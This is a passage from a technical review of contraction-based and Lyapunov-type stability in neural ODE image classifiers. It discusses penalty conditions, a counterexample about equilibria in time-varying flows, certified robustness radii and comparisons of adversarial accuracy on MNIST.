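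Zakwan and colleagues varied the target $\rho$ from 0.1 to 15 and found no significant change in accuracy on clean, noisy or FGSM-attacked digits. If the networks had reached their targets, the guaranteed factor would have fallen from 0.995 to 0.47 over this range. Varying the penalty weight from 0.1 to 50 also made little difference.

If the filter penalty is zero with $\rho > 0$, the differential equation is guaranteed to contract at every state, not just at the training states. This condition is demanding because the activation slopes in the experiments go down to 0.1. With $\rho=2$, the weight at the centre of each channel's own filter has to be below $-10$, and lower still if the other weights are not zero. Checking the condition after training would take a few sums per channel, but the paper does not report whether any trained network met it.

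Even a Jacobian penalty of zero would not provide such a guarantee. In the bistable equation $\dot x=x-x^3$, suppose all training features are at $\pm1$. The Jacobian there is $-2$, so the penalty is zero for any $\rho$ up to 4, yet the trajectories at $1$ and $-1$ stay 2 apart forever. Zakwan and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty is weaker than their definition and promotes only local contraction. Protection against an attack would depend on the size of the contracting neighbourhoods, which the penalty does not control.

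#### Contraction without an equilibrium

The 2025 paper also states that contraction makes all trajectories converge to an equilibrium. This is true of a time-invariant flow that contracts on the whole state space, but not of the time-varying models that the paper studies, which can have different weights at every step. The earlier example $\dot x = t-x$ is a counterexample. Its solutions are

$$x(t) = t-1+(x(0)+1)\,e^{-t}.$$

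The solutions converge to each other and to the moving point $t-1$, but no constant state solves the equation. The earlier paper by Zakwan and colleagues uses the correct term, "equilibrium trajectory".

The mistake matters because it makes contraction look like a stronger version of Lyapunov stability. A time-varying model may have no equilibrium, but the pairwise bound still holds. The paper's concern about lost expressiveness remains valid after the correction, because trajectories that converge to each other lose information about the image whether or not they approach an equilibrium.

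### From a bound to certified radii

None of these contraction experiments on neural ODE image classifiers reports certified radii. The closest result is for a toy problem with six training points in the plane, in the 2022 paper by Zakwan and colleagues. They computed the largest perturbation that leaves every point correctly classified, which was 0.21 for an ordinary neural ODE and 0.7 for the contractive one.

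The MNIST bound from De Marinis and colleagues shows what a certificate would look like. Since $\|A_2\|=1$, the difference between any two classes' output weights has norm at most $\sqrt2$. An image with a margin of 3 therefore has a certified Euclidean radius of

$$\frac{3}{\sqrt2\times104.6\,\|A_1\|} \approx \frac{0.02}{\|A_1\|},$$

where $\|A_1\|$ is at least 1. Under a single-step attack of Euclidean size 0.3, the same network still classified 93.56% of test images correctly. The true robustness lies somewhere in that wide gap. If one could lower $\delta$ to zero and keep the margin at 3, the radius would rise to $2.1/\|A_1\|$, but stabilisation may shrink the margins too. A rigorous certificate would also need a proven upper bound on the logarithmic norm instead of the result of a gradient search, and an allowance for the Euler steps.

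Work on discrete networks has gone further. *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021) turns convex potential flows into layers with Lipschitz constant at most 1 and reports certified accuracy on several datasets. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) uses contraction to build test cases whose robustness is known in advance. If each of $D$ convolutional blocks shrinks the largest pixel change by a factor $\lambda<1$, and no other layer precedes them, the label is safe when the margin $\Gamma$ at the original image satisfies

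$$\Gamma > \|w_y\|_1\,\lambda^D\,\epsilon,$$

where $w_y$ holds the output weights of the correct class and the other scores are fixed at zero. With $\lambda=0.9$, $D=20$ and $\|w_y\|_1=10$, a margin of 1.22 times the perturbation size is enough. These are constructed examples, so they do not show that a trained classifier can combine strong contraction with large margins.

### No direct comparison under strong attacks

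No published study appears to train Lyapunov-type and contraction-type neural ODEs on the same images and test both with AutoAttack or a comparably strong attack. The MNIST experiment by Guglielmi and colleagues comes closest. Their corrected model beat SODEF by 19 points at a perturbation of 0.06, but only under FGSM, which can give a seriously inaccurate measure of robustness for a model like SODEF. The later comparison by De Marinis and colleagues does not provide this test either, because its "KangODEnet" copies only SODEF's fixed output layer, without its stability training. Zhao and colleagues compared several notions of stability under attack, but for graph networks, and found that the most robust models were Hamiltonian flows that are also Lyapunov stable.

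Accuracy figures from different papers do not reliably show which method is more robust. Under FGSM perturbations of size 0.03 on MNIST, the penalised network of Zakwan and colleagues kept 68% accuracy, while the unstabilised neural ODE of Guglielmi and colleagues kept 79.7%.
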